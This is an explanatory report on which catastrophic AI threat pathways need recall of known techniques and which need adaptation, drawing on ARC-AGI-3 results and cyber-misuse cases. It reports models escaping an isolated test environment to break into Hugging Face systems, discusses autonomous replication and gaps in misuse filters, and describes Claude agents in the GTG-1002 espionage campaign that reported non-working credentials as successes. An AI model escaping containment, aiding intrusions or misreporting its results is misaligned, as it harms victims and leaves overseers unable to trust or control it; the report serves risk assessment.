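# Which catastrophic AI threats depend on adapting to new situations, and which on recalling known techniques

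## What it means to recall a technique, adapt one or invent one

A threat pathway is a sequence of steps by which an AI system, or a person using one, could cause catastrophic harm. Laws and researchers set different thresholds for "catastrophic". *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives the examples of several million deaths or severe disruption of the global social and political order. AI companies and government institutes test which of these steps a new model could carry out, or help a person carry out. Most of these models are large language models, programs that developers train on vast amounts of text and code from before a certain date, called the training cutoff.

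Some steps on a threat pathway need only existing written knowledge. At other steps that knowledge is not enough, because the network or laboratory differs from anything in the texts. Recall means producing a fact, procedure or piece of code that is already on record. Adaptation means working out, during the task, how to act in a situation that known procedures do not fit. Invention means producing a method that nobody had published. A model can be very good at recall and poor at adaptation, so a safety test that mixes the two may make it look more or less dangerous than it is.

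### A repair with the wrong manual

Suppose a volunteer at a repair workshop receives a washing machine that ends its cycle full of water. The only manual available covers an older model from the same maker.

| What the repairer does | What the manual offers | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Unplugs the machine, drains it through the front hatch and cleans the filter | The exact procedure | Recall |
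| Looks up the error code, fails to find it, and goes by the symptom: standing water often means a blocked pump | Other codes, and general advice on drainage | Mostly recall, with a little adaptation in deciding which advice applies |
| Finds the back panel sealed, tips the machine over and reaches the pump from below | Instructions for going in through the back | Slight adaptation: familiar steps in a new arrangement |
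| Takes a coin out of the pump and reassembles everything, but the drum still does not empty; tests the pump alone, and it runs | Nothing | Adaptation: the first plan has failed, and the test narrows down the cause |
| Follows a thin air tube to a part that the old model lacked, guesses that the part senses the water level, and finds the tube pinched | Nothing | Adaptation |
| Cannot buy a new sensor, and builds one on a principle that nobody has described | Nothing | Invention |

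For a mechanic who remembers that sensor from twenty other machines, the fifth step is recall, even though the repair looks the same to an onlooker. Whether a step counts as recall or adaptation therefore depends on what the solver already knew. This is hard to establish for a language model, because few people outside the developer know what was in its training data. Whether a step counts as invention depends on the public record. A repairer who unknowingly reinvents a sensor from a 1970s patent has adapted rather than invented, and only a search of the literature would reveal that the sensor already existed.

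The boundaries are also matters of degree. Much of the research on this borrows from the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, who distinguished three modes of creativity. As *Universe of Thoughts* (2025) summarises her, combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, exploratory creativity searches a space of possibilities for ones nobody has tried, and transformational creativity changes one of the rules that define the space. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) classes move 37 by AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, as exploratory because it was startling but stayed within the rules of Go. Its examples of transformational creativity are relativity and non-Euclidean geometry. Invention, as defined above, includes both exploratory and transformational creativity, so unpublished methods should not all be treated as equally large feats.

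In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) used Boden's scheme to design mathematics problems, which they generated from 40 templates to control which skills a model practised before the test. In the problems closest to recall, a model that had practised counting rectangles inside an octagon had to count them inside a twelve-sided figure. A harder set required combining two skills the model had learned separately. For example, a model that had learned to find common factors of whole numbers and roots of polynomials had to find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials. The hardest set required a new strategy, such as counting every possible word and subtracting the excess when the model had practised listing cases. After training, models from Alibaba's Qwen family improved notably on larger versions of familiar problems, but their gains were limited on the combinations and small or absent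 on problems that needed a new strategy.

Those results are for models from mid-2025, so we can't infer from them what the best models can do now. It still holds, though, that having two skills does not guarantee being able to combine them. Even when every step of a pathway is in a textbook, getting from one step to the next may take some adaptation.

### Skill held and skill acquired

The idea behind most tests of adaptation comes from *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) by François Chollet, then a researcher at Google. Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, and regarded skill itself as only the "crystallized output" of that process. Judging a system's intelligence therefore requires knowing how wide the range of tasks is, how much the new tasks differ from the old ones, how much knowledge the system started with, and how much experience it needed.

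Chollet argues that developers can easily give a program skill at a task, by supplying enough examples, without giving it the ability to handle new situations. A program could store an enormous table of situations, each with a suitable action, and respond to anything new by looking up the nearest entry. Given unlimited examples, it could master any video game, but it would have almost no ability to cope with a game outside its table. People tend to miss this because a person who plays chess well must have learned to, and has presumably shown an ability that would be useful elsewhere. That inference fails for a machine that reached the same skill by another route. His example, from that time, was OpenAI Five, a program that had the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice at the video game Dota 2. It beat top players, but within days of its public release, players who were not champions had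 found ways to beat it reliably.

Chollet set out a scale of generalisation, meaning the ability to handle situations unlike those met before. A noughts-and-crosses program that runs through every possible position shows none, because no position is new to it. An image classifier that sorts new photographs of cats and dogs shows local generalisation. A robot that could walk into any kitchen and make coffee would show broad generalisation, because its makers could not have foreseen every kitchen. He put open-ended ability on entirely new tasks at the top, with humans and perhaps other intelligent species as the only examples. He placed the deep-learning systems of 2019 no higher than local generalisation, a verdict that is now badly out of date.

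He also distinguished situations that are new only to the system from those that are also new to its developer. If an engineer has seen the puzzle and written the solution into the program, the engineer, rather than the system, did the adapting.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in the form of a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion can be reduced to it. For judging threats, a more important limitation is that Chollet's definition discounts recalled skill, which can do harm by itself. Chollet was right, for his purposes, to discount skill that developers had produced with more training data. But a hospital locked out of its records is no better off if the attacking model's technique came from its training data. The definition helps mainly in predicting where recalled skill will fail.

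### Four kinds of evidence

Outside observers need indirect evidence to distinguish recall from adaptation, and that evidence usually reflects more than the model alone. An AI agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that gives the model tools and memory and runs it in a loop so it can act. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating both together.

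**Hidden environments.** A model that succeeds in an environment the testers built and kept secret cannot have memorised the solution, but it may still know the type of problem extremely well. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes an example involving Google's Gemini 3 and one of the foundation's earlier puzzle sets, in which numbers stand for colours. The instructions named neither the test nor the colour code, yet in its reasoning the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches the puzzles' code. The foundation concluded that data from the test was well represented in the model. It also described how a developer could make a model this familiar with the puzzles without seeing the secret ones. The developer would have a model generate similar puzzles, check the answers automatically, and train on the successful reasoning, perhaps millions of times.

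A model's release date matters for the same reason. The Decoder, a technology news site, noted that Anthropic developed its model Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3, the foundation's test of learning in unfamiliar games, became public. Results on a private set of puzzle games suggested narrower gains. This does not show that Anthropic trained on the ARC-AGI-3 games.

A harness can make a score overstate or understate a model's ability. Someone who knows the environment can write hints into the harness, and the score then partly reflects that person's insight. A sparse harness can hide an ability the model has. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% when it had to rely on its own notes and 99.9% when the software preserved the model's reasoning between moves.

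**Events after the training cutoff.** A model whose training data ended last year cannot recall a software flaw that came to light last month, so testers can use real events instead of building secret tests. But it is hard to establish what the model has seen. Developers keep training models after the main body of data is complete, and a model with a search tool may look up the answer on the web. Removing names is a weak precaution. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) hid the names of the public ARC-AGI-3 games from the models it tested, and still could not rule out that a model released after the games had recognised one by its appearance or behaviour.

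New events are also seldom entirely new. A flaw from last month may belong to a class that textbooks have described for twenty years. If dealing with it takes a standard procedure with one detail changed, success shows only slight adaptation.

Developers can remove the relevant knowledge by filtering a subject out of the training data, or by altering a finished model so that it no longer produces the material. Whatever the model can still do is not plain recall of the missing texts. But filters miss some material, and a fact may survive in a paraphrase or in text on a related subject. A model that seems to have worked something out may therefore be recalling it from text the filter missed.

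If a model fails after the knowledge is removed, the result is just as hard to interpret, because adapting also requires knowledge. The ARC Prize Foundation argues that current models reason well only in domains that their training covers and where they can check their answers exactly. If so, removing the knowledge would damage both recall and adaptation, and the test could not separate them. The foundation adds that human reasoning does not depend on domain knowledge in this way. That seems too strong, since the repairer above would have made no progress without knowing what a pump is.

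**What happens when the first plan fails.** A system that only recalls techniques can only repeat the failed step or work through the standard alternatives. A system that adapts chooses an action to find out which of two explanations for the failure is right. A final score doesn't show which of these happened, so someone has to read the record of the attempt. ARC Prize staff did this for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, going through 160 replays along with the models' written reasoning.

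Persistence is easy to mistake for adaptation. A program that tries things blindly will succeed at some tasks if it has enough attempts, so ARC-AGI-3 scores a player by the number of moves it needs. Visible self-correction can also make results worse. Sun and colleagues found that models from 2025 often reached a correct solution and then abandoned it after further reasoning. *Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) cites an analysis in which agents correctly identified what a single action did but still misunderstood the game as a whole. Developers can also teach models to recover from errors. A model trained on thousands of examples of failed attempts followed by sensible repairs may have learned a general habit of recovering, or it may be reproducing a familiar repair, and one transcript will rarely be enough to tell which.

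### The pathways and who has to adapt

In misuse, a person is present and can do some of the adapting. The model's contribution is usually measured as uplift, which is how much better a person performs with the model than with the internet or other ordinary resources alone. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes every actor as starting with some of what the harm requires, whether money, training, equipment or access. AI supplies some of what is missing, and the harm becomes feasible only if that closes the remaining gap. The same model can therefore pose quite different risks when used by a novice, an expert or a state.

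This implies that a model with excellent recall and little else is most useful to someone who can supply the adaptation. Capable people working outside their own field may gain the most from its recall, because a complete novice would probably get stuck at the first surprise and a leading specialist already knows the material.

Chin sorts pathways by whether humans or AI systems carry them out, and the five relevant here fall at different points on that spectrum.

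Cyber intrusion means entering computer systems without permission to steal, extort or disrupt. It becomes catastrophic if the targets include critical infrastructure such as power or water. Either the human attacker or the AI can do the adapting. An attacker may take scripts from a model and decide what to do when a network differs from what they expected, but because the work is entirely digital, an AI agent could in principle handle these surprises too.

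In biological weapons assistance, a person who wants to make and release a dangerous pathogen turns to a model for help. Chin found no credible claims, as of 2025, that models had suggested previously unknown routes, and saw the danger in the help they give with existing ones. The person in the lab does much of the adapting, which requires tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put in writing. The model may do some of the adapting too. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, the *International AI Safety Report* of 2026 found that models can help troubleshoot laboratory procedures, but that the effect on real-world risk remained substantially uncertain.

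Autonomous replication is an AI agent copying itself to other machines and keeping the copies running without human help. The model must therefore do any adapting itself when a new machine differs from the last. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, calls this ability "autonomous replication and adaptation".

In AI-driven AI research, models do the work of producing better models. The worry is that their abilities then grow faster than anyone can check them. Human researchers can still supply the ideas and notice when an experiment has gone wrong, so what the model must do itself depends on how much they still do. This is also the pathway most likely to need invention, because every competitor already has the published methods.

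Agents can also pursue a task by means that their operators did not intend. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in a cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. In such a case, the model must do any adapting itself, without human help. How much it has to adapt depends on the barrier, and a textbook technique may be enough to get past a badly configured one.

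### Why the difference might matter

If recall and adaptation are separate abilities, they should differ in when they appear in AI systems, how they spread and how easy they are to watch for. These are hypotheses to test against the cases.

Models should gain recall early, because they learn it directly from training on text. It should also spread quickly through open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. Developers cannot withdraw a model that people have already copied, and according to a summary by IISD, a policy institute, the 2026 edition found that misuse of such models is harder to prevent and trace. If a pathway needs only recall, the capability may therefore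 become widely available soon after the first model has it.

Where a developer does control access, recalled techniques are easier to filter. A filter is software that checks requests and answers for forbidden content, and it needs a description of what to look for. Known techniques have names, typical steps and recognisable code, so the developer can write that description in advance.

Adaptation might arrive later than recall, since a developer cannot supply it just by adding documents to the training data. It would also be harder to filter, because troubleshooting a failed connection looks much the same whether the user owns the server or is breaking into it, and each message may be innocent even when the session as a whole is not. A developer who keeps logs could look for long sessions, failed attempts, and actions whose only purpose is to learn how a system responds, but would have no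 logs from an open-weight model running on a private machine.

Each of these guesses could be wrong. A model that adapts well makes fewer mistakes, so the traces may fade just as the ability becomes dangerous. Adaptation may spread through open-weight models as fast as recall does. The interval between the two may have existed in 2024 but closed since, and a forecast that relies on it would then be falsely reassuring.

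## ARC-AGI-3: a test of learning in unfamiliar environments

The ARC Prize Foundation built 135 small video games for ARC-AGI-3, whose rules the player has to discover. The games have no connection to hacking or biology, but they test adaptation directly.

### How the games work

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the prompt contains little more than a statement that the model is playing a game and should try to win. The designers relied only on ideas that people have without schooling, such as solid objects, symmetry, gravity and things that pursue goals. They left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go".

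The foundation wanted to test four abilities, and a public game code-named cd82 shows how a player uses them together. Exploration means pressing keys to find out that one turns a container and another dips it in paint. Modelling means working out that the container's position determines where the paint goes. Goal-setting means recognising that the pattern in the corner of the screen is the target, since nobody tells the player to copy it. Planning and execution means choosing a series of turns and dips that reproduces the pattern, and changing the series if it goes wrong.

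Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones combine what the player has learned so far. To check that two games differed, the designers asked whether a single program that solved both could be less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. They published 25 games and kept 110 hidden. Half of the hidden games are for testing commercial models and half are for an annual competition. The designers designed the hidden games to be harder than the public ones and different from them.

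ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that 458 members of the public tried the games at a centre in San Francisco, with one attempt at each. The foundation kept only games that at least two people finished, which is all it means by saying that humans can solve 100% of the games. On the public games, participants finished 145 of 342 attempts, or about 42%. All ten players of one game finished it, but only two of 14 finished another.

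### Counting moves

The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people. For each level the model completes, the formula is:

**level score = (h ÷ a)²**

Here *h* is the number of actions a typical successful person needed and *a* is the number the model needed. If *h* is 20 and *a* is 50, the model's efficiency is 20 ÷ 50 = 0.4, and its score for the level is 0.4² = 16%. With 25 actions it would have scored 64%. Squaring heavily penalizes blind trial and error. The score for each level is capped at 115% so that one lucky shortcut can't dominate the result.

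Only moves in the game count toward the score. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* makes clear that a model can reason for any length of time between moves without losing points. The human figure is the median number of moves among first-time players who completed the level, so it excludes those who got stuck.

Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the game's score and the fifth for 5/15, so a score of 16% on the fourth level would add about 4.3 percentage points. Testers stop a model once it has used five times as many actions as a human. A model that completed every game as slowly as this limit allows would therefore score 4%, and a model that scores below 1% has rarely got beyond the opening levels.

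### From below 1% to nearly 100%

When the test came out in March 2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 led with 0.50%, ahead of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.40%), OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (0.20%) and xAI's Grok-4.20 (0.10%). The next models, GPT-5.5 (0.43%) and Opus 4.7 (0.18%), did not beat that score. Scores then rose to 7.78% for GPT-5.6 on 9 July and 30.16% for Opus 5 on 24 July, according to ARC Prize's *Results* page.

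On 2 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning. With the second harness and its highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing more actions than people, even on games that both could solve.

Changes to the scoring rules account for little of the rise. In April the foundation began using the median player, instead of the second-best, as its baseline and raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%. It estimates that these changes added about half a percentage point.

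Other developers soon caught up. The standard-harness scores below for later models come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the competition's results.

| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

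Many smaller models still score near the bottom on ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, scored only 2.55%, despite scoring 81.7% on the foundation's previous set of puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from a few fixed examples. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did about as well on the older puzzles, with 83.9%, but reached 72.44% on ARC-AGI-3. Different harnesses may account for some of that difference, but being good at working out rules from fixed examples evidently does not guarantee that a model can find them by acting.

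The ability is not limited to the big companies, though. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports that a system using an open-source Qwen model scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, running for nine hours on a single graphics card without internet access. Frieder built the system for this competition and trained some versions of it on records of earlier attempts, so the score isn't comparable with those in the table. But it came only three months after Astra's. If adaptation spreads more slowly than recall through models that anyone can run, the delay here was short.

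### What the memory settings changed

The standard harness keeps a model's visible notes but discards its private reasoning after every move. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and brief comments on them, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves.

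OpenAI instead kept the reasoning and had the model continue from a summary when the record grew too long. With both changes, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the same games.

OpenAI has an obvious interest in a high score, but the foundation's own runs of Astra support the same conclusion. With the standard harness, Astra's score rose from 17.5% at the lowest reasoning setting to 62.7% at the maximum. With its reasoning preserved, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting. In the standard harness, the model had presumably used much of the extra reasoning to reconstruct what it had already worked out. Oddly, Astra scored 35.2% in that harness with reasoning switched off, about twice its result at the low setting. A model that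 can't reason in private may write more of its thinking into the notes that the harness keeps, although nobody seems to have tested this.

*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) is only partly right in its headline claim. With similar memory settings, GPT-5.6 Sol scored no higher than 38.3% on the easier public games, and in the standard harness Astra scored eight times as high as its predecessor. The new model was much better at these games, and scores in the standard harness showed only part of the improvement.

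Some harnesses give the model a strategy for playing. Before the launch, researchers at Duke University built one after studying three of the public games. With it, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that has models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened, and plan with it. Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together reached 99%, but the games were public, and the team reran games with weak scores using the second model and kept the better result. The harness that preserved Astra's reasoning offers no such strategy. It only lets the model remember, so the gap between 62.7% and 99.9% is a fairly clean measure of how much forgetting lowers the score.

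The foundation keeps the standard harness because it tests every company's model in the same way, and the foundation says a future general intelligence should manage under those conditions. The higher score is more useful for judging threats, because OpenAI uses the memory settings that produced it in its ordinary products, and an attacker has no reason to choose software that discards the model's memory.

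### Where the earlier models went wrong

ARC Prize reviewed replays of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 and found three common failures. Most often, the models identified what an action did but never turned it into a rule for the whole game. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified by its sixth move that one key turned the container and another dipped it in paint, but it did not combine the two actions to copy the target and scored zero.

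A second failure came from recall. The models mistook unfamiliar games for familiar ones, such as Tetris, Pong or Frogger, and wasted moves testing rules that did not apply. For example, GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as the brick-breaking game Breakout.

Completing a level could also reinforce a model's false belief about the game. In a game called ka59, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 moves while believing that a click teleported its character. The belief was false, but the level could be finished despite it. The second level required pushing objects into matching shapes, but Opus kept clicking on the targets and never recovered.

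The two models also failed in different ways. Opus tended to settle on a theory too early and keep acting on it. GPT-5.5 generated more hypotheses, often including the right one, but didn't commit to any of them.

OpenAI's later experiment makes some of this harder to interpret. A player that loses its plans after every move will have trouble building a theory of the game, whatever its ability. But forgetting is a poor explanation for the ka59 result, because Opus carried a wrong theory forward in that game.

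Astra's recorded games, by contrast, show adaptation. It devised a compact notation for each game to track the positions of objects, the rules it had found and its unfinished plans. In another harness, which let it write and run code, it began a maze game by writing a program to find a route. When guards appeared, it added rules for combat, and later a model of how patrols moved. It also wrote a program to compare its predictions with what it observed.

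### What a closed game leaves out

ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is a general intelligence. The games are deterministic and closed-ended, and ARC Prize says they do not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

Each of those properties makes learning easier. In a deterministic game, the same move in the same position always has the same result, so one careful experiment can establish a rule. In a laboratory, the same procedure can work one day and fail the next for no visible reason. The player of a closed-ended game knows that a solution exists, whereas an intruder in a computer network may be searching for a way in that doesn't exist. The games also don't change until the player moves, and a wasted move only lowers the score. In a real network, a wasted move may alert the defenders, who can then change the network's defenses.

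The games do not require much invention either, because the player has to discover rules that a designer has already created. According to Faisal, the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

### Whether a model must keep what it learns

Astra kept what it worked out about a game in its context, the text a model can take in at once, or in its notes. Its weights, the numbers set during training, didn't change. This is learning within a task. Continual learning means that a model keeps what it learns after deployment and uses it in later tasks. ARC Prize sometimes uses "continual learning" to mean carrying a lesson from one level to the next, but those levels are part of the same game. ARC-AGI-3 does not measure whether a model gets better at new games after playing others.

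People disagree about how much this matters for danger. One view is that models without continual learning remain far from dangerous autonomy, however well they do in a twenty-minute game. A new employee becomes useful over months by absorbing thousands of small corrections, many of which they could not put into words. A model that starts every task from the same weights will repeat its mistakes. An agent that had to keep itself running on other people's machines for a year, or run a long research programme, would keep meeting unfamiliar problems and would need to use what it learned from each one to handle the next.

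The opposing view is that notes and long context already let models retain much of what they learn. Frieder's agents kept files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts, which they could still use after filling one context and starting another. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and co-authors won the competition's best-paper prize with a system that gives a model its complete history and lets it search that history with code. In principle, agents could use such files across tasks. Developers can also train lessons into the next model's weights, and new models can follow quickly, as when GPT-6, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 appeared within eleven weeks.

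The results clearly favour the second view for learning within a task. Much of the apparent inability to learn was a failure to remember, and simple record-keeping removed most of it. The question is still open for learning between tasks. A note helps only if the model identifies something worth recording and retrieves it at the right moment, and tacit knowledge may not fit into a note. Notes can also preserve errors, and Opus would have been worse off if it had saved its theory of ka59 for future games.

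The disagreement depends on how long a dangerous task has to be. An agent could complete a weekend-long intrusion without remembering earlier tasks. Replicating for months, or doing research that builds on its own results, probably requires much more memory of earlier work. The lack of continual learning is therefore a reason to expect threats that involve long tasks to arrive later, but it offers little reassurance about threats that involve only short ones.

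### Testing a system that goes on learning

Developers test a model before release and rely on the results for as long as people use it, which assumes that the model doesn't change after testing. Suppose a model fails a dangerous task in all 20 attempts, always at the same obstacle, and the developer releases it on that basis. One customer's copy then spends six months maintaining servers and keeps what it learns, including how to get past that kind of obstacle. The test result may no longer hold for this copy. Another customer's copy has learned something else, so testing one would reveal little about the other.

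How serious this is depends on where the learning is stored. If it is in a file of notes, testers can read the file, run their tests with it loaded, or delete it. If the learning changes the model's weights, testers have nothing comparable to read and can only repeat the tests. Preserved reasoning falls in between, because it is easy to delete but outsiders may not be able to inspect it. For example, ARC Prize could not see the reasoning that its second harness carried from one of Astra's moves to the next.

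ARC-AGI-3 also gives some idea of how large the error could be. Memory within a single game raised Astra's score by 37 percentage points. A safety test whose harness discards that memory could understate a dangerous ability by a similar amount, even if the model learns nothing after release. If the model does learn after release, testers would need to give it a realistic store of notes before the test and repeat the test as the store grows.

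Continual learning would also make the tests unreliable as measures of adaptation. The foundation gave each person only one attempt at a game because a second would have measured memory. If a model kept what it learned, each hidden game would be new to it only once. After that, a good score could come from recall, so testers would need new games for every run.

### Whether low scores meant that threats were years away

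In April 2026, the best models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3's games, which untrained people can solve. By September that was no longer true, so a reader could no longer cite those scores to argue that models cannot adapt and that threats that depend on adaptation must be years away.

It was already shaky in April. The Duke harness had raised Opus 4.6 from zero to 97.1% on one game, so the model had some of the ability, but the standard harness was not bringing it out. Even if the premise had been sound, the conclusion would not have followed, because a low score doesn't show how fast models are improving. The foundation's earlier tests would have been a better guide to that. Models took about five years to beat its first set of puzzles, from 2019. The second set came out in March 2025, and by June 2026 a model had scored 89% on it. Models beat ARC-AGI-3 in less than six months.

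Outsiders can't rule out that the companies trained their models on large numbers of similar games. Even if the companies did, the training would have had to teach the models something about exploring unfamiliar games, because the hidden games differ from the public ones by design. This explanation isn't very reassuring, because if a few months of targeted training can produce this much adaptation in games, developers may be able to do the same in any field where a computer can generate the practice tasks and check the results.

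Astra learned quickly where feedback was immediate and accurate and mistakes did little harm, so a near-perfect score doesn't show that a model can adapt to anything. Parts of a cyber intrusion offer similar conditions, since a command on a computer usually either works or returns an error. Growing a pathogen is much less like this, because an experiment can take days and fail for no clear reason. The September results should therefore shorten timeline estimates considerably more for digital pathways than for those that require laboratory work.

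## What attackers have used AI for: the FortiGate campaign and 832 banned accounts

Attackers don't always need a model that can adapt to new situations. In early 2026, an attacker with modest skills broke into hundreds of networks, using AI mainly for well-known techniques.

### 600 firewalls without a new technique

A FortiGate is a firewall, a device that controls traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, an attacker got into more than 600 of them in over 55 countries, according to *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) by AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business. AWS thinks the attacker was a Russian-speaking individual or small group who wanted money, had low-to-medium technical skill and had no known link to a state.

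The attacker got into the firewalls by trying commonly reused passwords, without exploiting any flaw in them. The firewalls' owners had left the administrators' login pages open to the internet with only a password to protect them. In several organisations, the attacker then copied the whole database of user credentials and targeted the backup servers. AWS sees this as possible preparation for ransomware, since a victim without backups has more reason to pay.

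Investigators know a good deal about how the attacker used AI because the attacker left plans, notes and source code on a publicly accessible server. The attacker used at least two commercial AI services. One wrote tools and drew up plans with step-by-step instructions, time estimates and expected success rates. The other gave extra advice when the attacker got stuck inside a network. Once, the attacker submitted a full map of a victim's internal systems, with working credentials, and asked for a plan to reach the rest.

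The notes also record repeated failures. Some owners had patched the targeted software or blocked access to it. Others ran a version of the operating system on which the attack didn't work. The models' commands were technically accurate, but AWS found that the attacker "struggles to adapt when conditions differ from the plan". When an attack failed, the attacker couldn't fix it or think of a different one, and moved on to an easier target.

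This campaign relied on recalling known techniques at scale. A standard plan only has to work on some networks if each attempt takes little effort. Suppose it works on one firewall in 50. An attacker who tries 30,000 gets into 600 without solving any unfamiliar problems. (AWS doesn't report the number of attempts, so these numbers are only an illustration.) AI reduced the effort of making each attempt and handling the results, and choosing easy victims made adaptation unnecessary.

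Moving on to easier targets doesn't work for an attacker who must get into one particular power company. It could still contribute to a catastrophe if hundreds of hospitals or water companies had the same weakness and the attacker didn't care which of them suffered.

The case is weaker evidence of what the models could do. AWS doesn't report how often the attacker passed error messages back to them, and a model can't revise a failed plan without information about why it failed. Recall was enough for 600 break-ins, but the commercial models of February 2026 may still have been able to adapt.

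### What 832 accounts asked for

A single campaign can't show what attackers usually want from AI. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators found the accounts. The study leaves out other accounts banned in the same period that lacked enough detail to classify.

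For each account, the team summarized the activity, picked out the techniques the summary mentioned, and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of known attack techniques. The catalogue groups techniques under 14 "tactics", the attacker's aims at each stage, such as getting in or stealing data. The team recorded 13,873 observations, covering all 14 tactics and 482 techniques.

| What the account used the model for | Share of the 832 accounts |
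|---|---|
| Developing tools before an attack | 69% (574 accounts) |
| Making malicious files or code harder to recognise | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised computer | 55.9% |
| Weakening a victim's defences | 54.9% |
| Moving through a network already entered | 6.5% (54 accounts) |

Only 0.7% of the observations, roughly 100 of 13,873, involved lateral movement, which means moving from one machine to others inside a network. Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers used models far more for preparation than for making decisions in a live network.

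Recall is more useful for preparing an attack than for moving through a network, because someone writing a tool can work from documentation and examples, while an intruder has to find out what an unfamiliar network contains. But the stage of an attack is only a rough guide to how much adaptation it needs. Debugging malware can take a lot of adaptation, for example, and using a stolen password on another machine may take none.

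The low figure for lateral movement could have explanations other than the models being bad at it. Many of these accounts may never have got into a network. Some attackers may have preferred to move through networks by hand or with another company's model, and Claude may have refused some requests.

The count can't show whether attackers invented techniques or recalled known ones, because the catalogue's categories are broad. Every observation fitted one of them, but an attack on a flaw that nobody had reported goes under the same heading as an attack on one that is ten years old.

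### Which accounts looked most dangerous

Anthropic also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding up how threatening the user appears, how much the model contributed, and how much harm resulted or could have. Traditional risk formulas multiply such factors, so a single zero makes the whole score zero. Guru and colleagues chose addition because they wanted to notice cases such as a novice who accidentally produces a working attack tool. Multiplying would score that case zero because the novice has no bad intent. The drawback is that the score measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

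The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement had a mean risk score of 56.4, against 46.8 for the whole group, and no other technique was as good a marker of high risk. Part of that gap may come from how the score is calculated, since it counts the model's contribution and the potential harm, and using the model inside a victim's network tends to raise both. The evidence would be stronger if these accounts had also done more damage by some separate measure.

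The number of techniques an account used correlated with its risk score at only 0.27, accounting for about 7% of the variation, although investigators have traditionally taken a wide range of techniques as a sign of a dangerous attacker. The median account used 16 techniques, which five years earlier might have pointed to a well-funded group. If a model can supply any catalogued technique on request, knowing many of them no longer sets an attacker apart. The user's technical skill was almost as weak a predictor, with a correlation of 0.28 after the team removed skill from the score.

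### GTG-1002: an agent that chose the next step

In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group and labelled GTG-1002. The group received the maximum risk score of 100, yet it used 30 catalogued techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts and fewer than several low-risk ones.

The difference was in how the techniques were combined. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the operators entered a target and a harness divided the attack into small tasks for copies of Claude. The agents mapped networks they had never seen, tested which stolen credentials opened which systems, and used the results to choose where to go next. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one typical sequence, it worked on a victim's database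 for two to six hours, and a person then spent five to 20 minutes reviewing the results and approving what to take.

Each of those steps was familiar, but their order depended on what the agent had just found. That is slight adaptation, like reaching the washing machine's pump from below. The adaptation was also unreliable, because Claude sometimes reported credentials that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery. An agent that records a failed step as a success will choose the next step badly, so people had to check its results.

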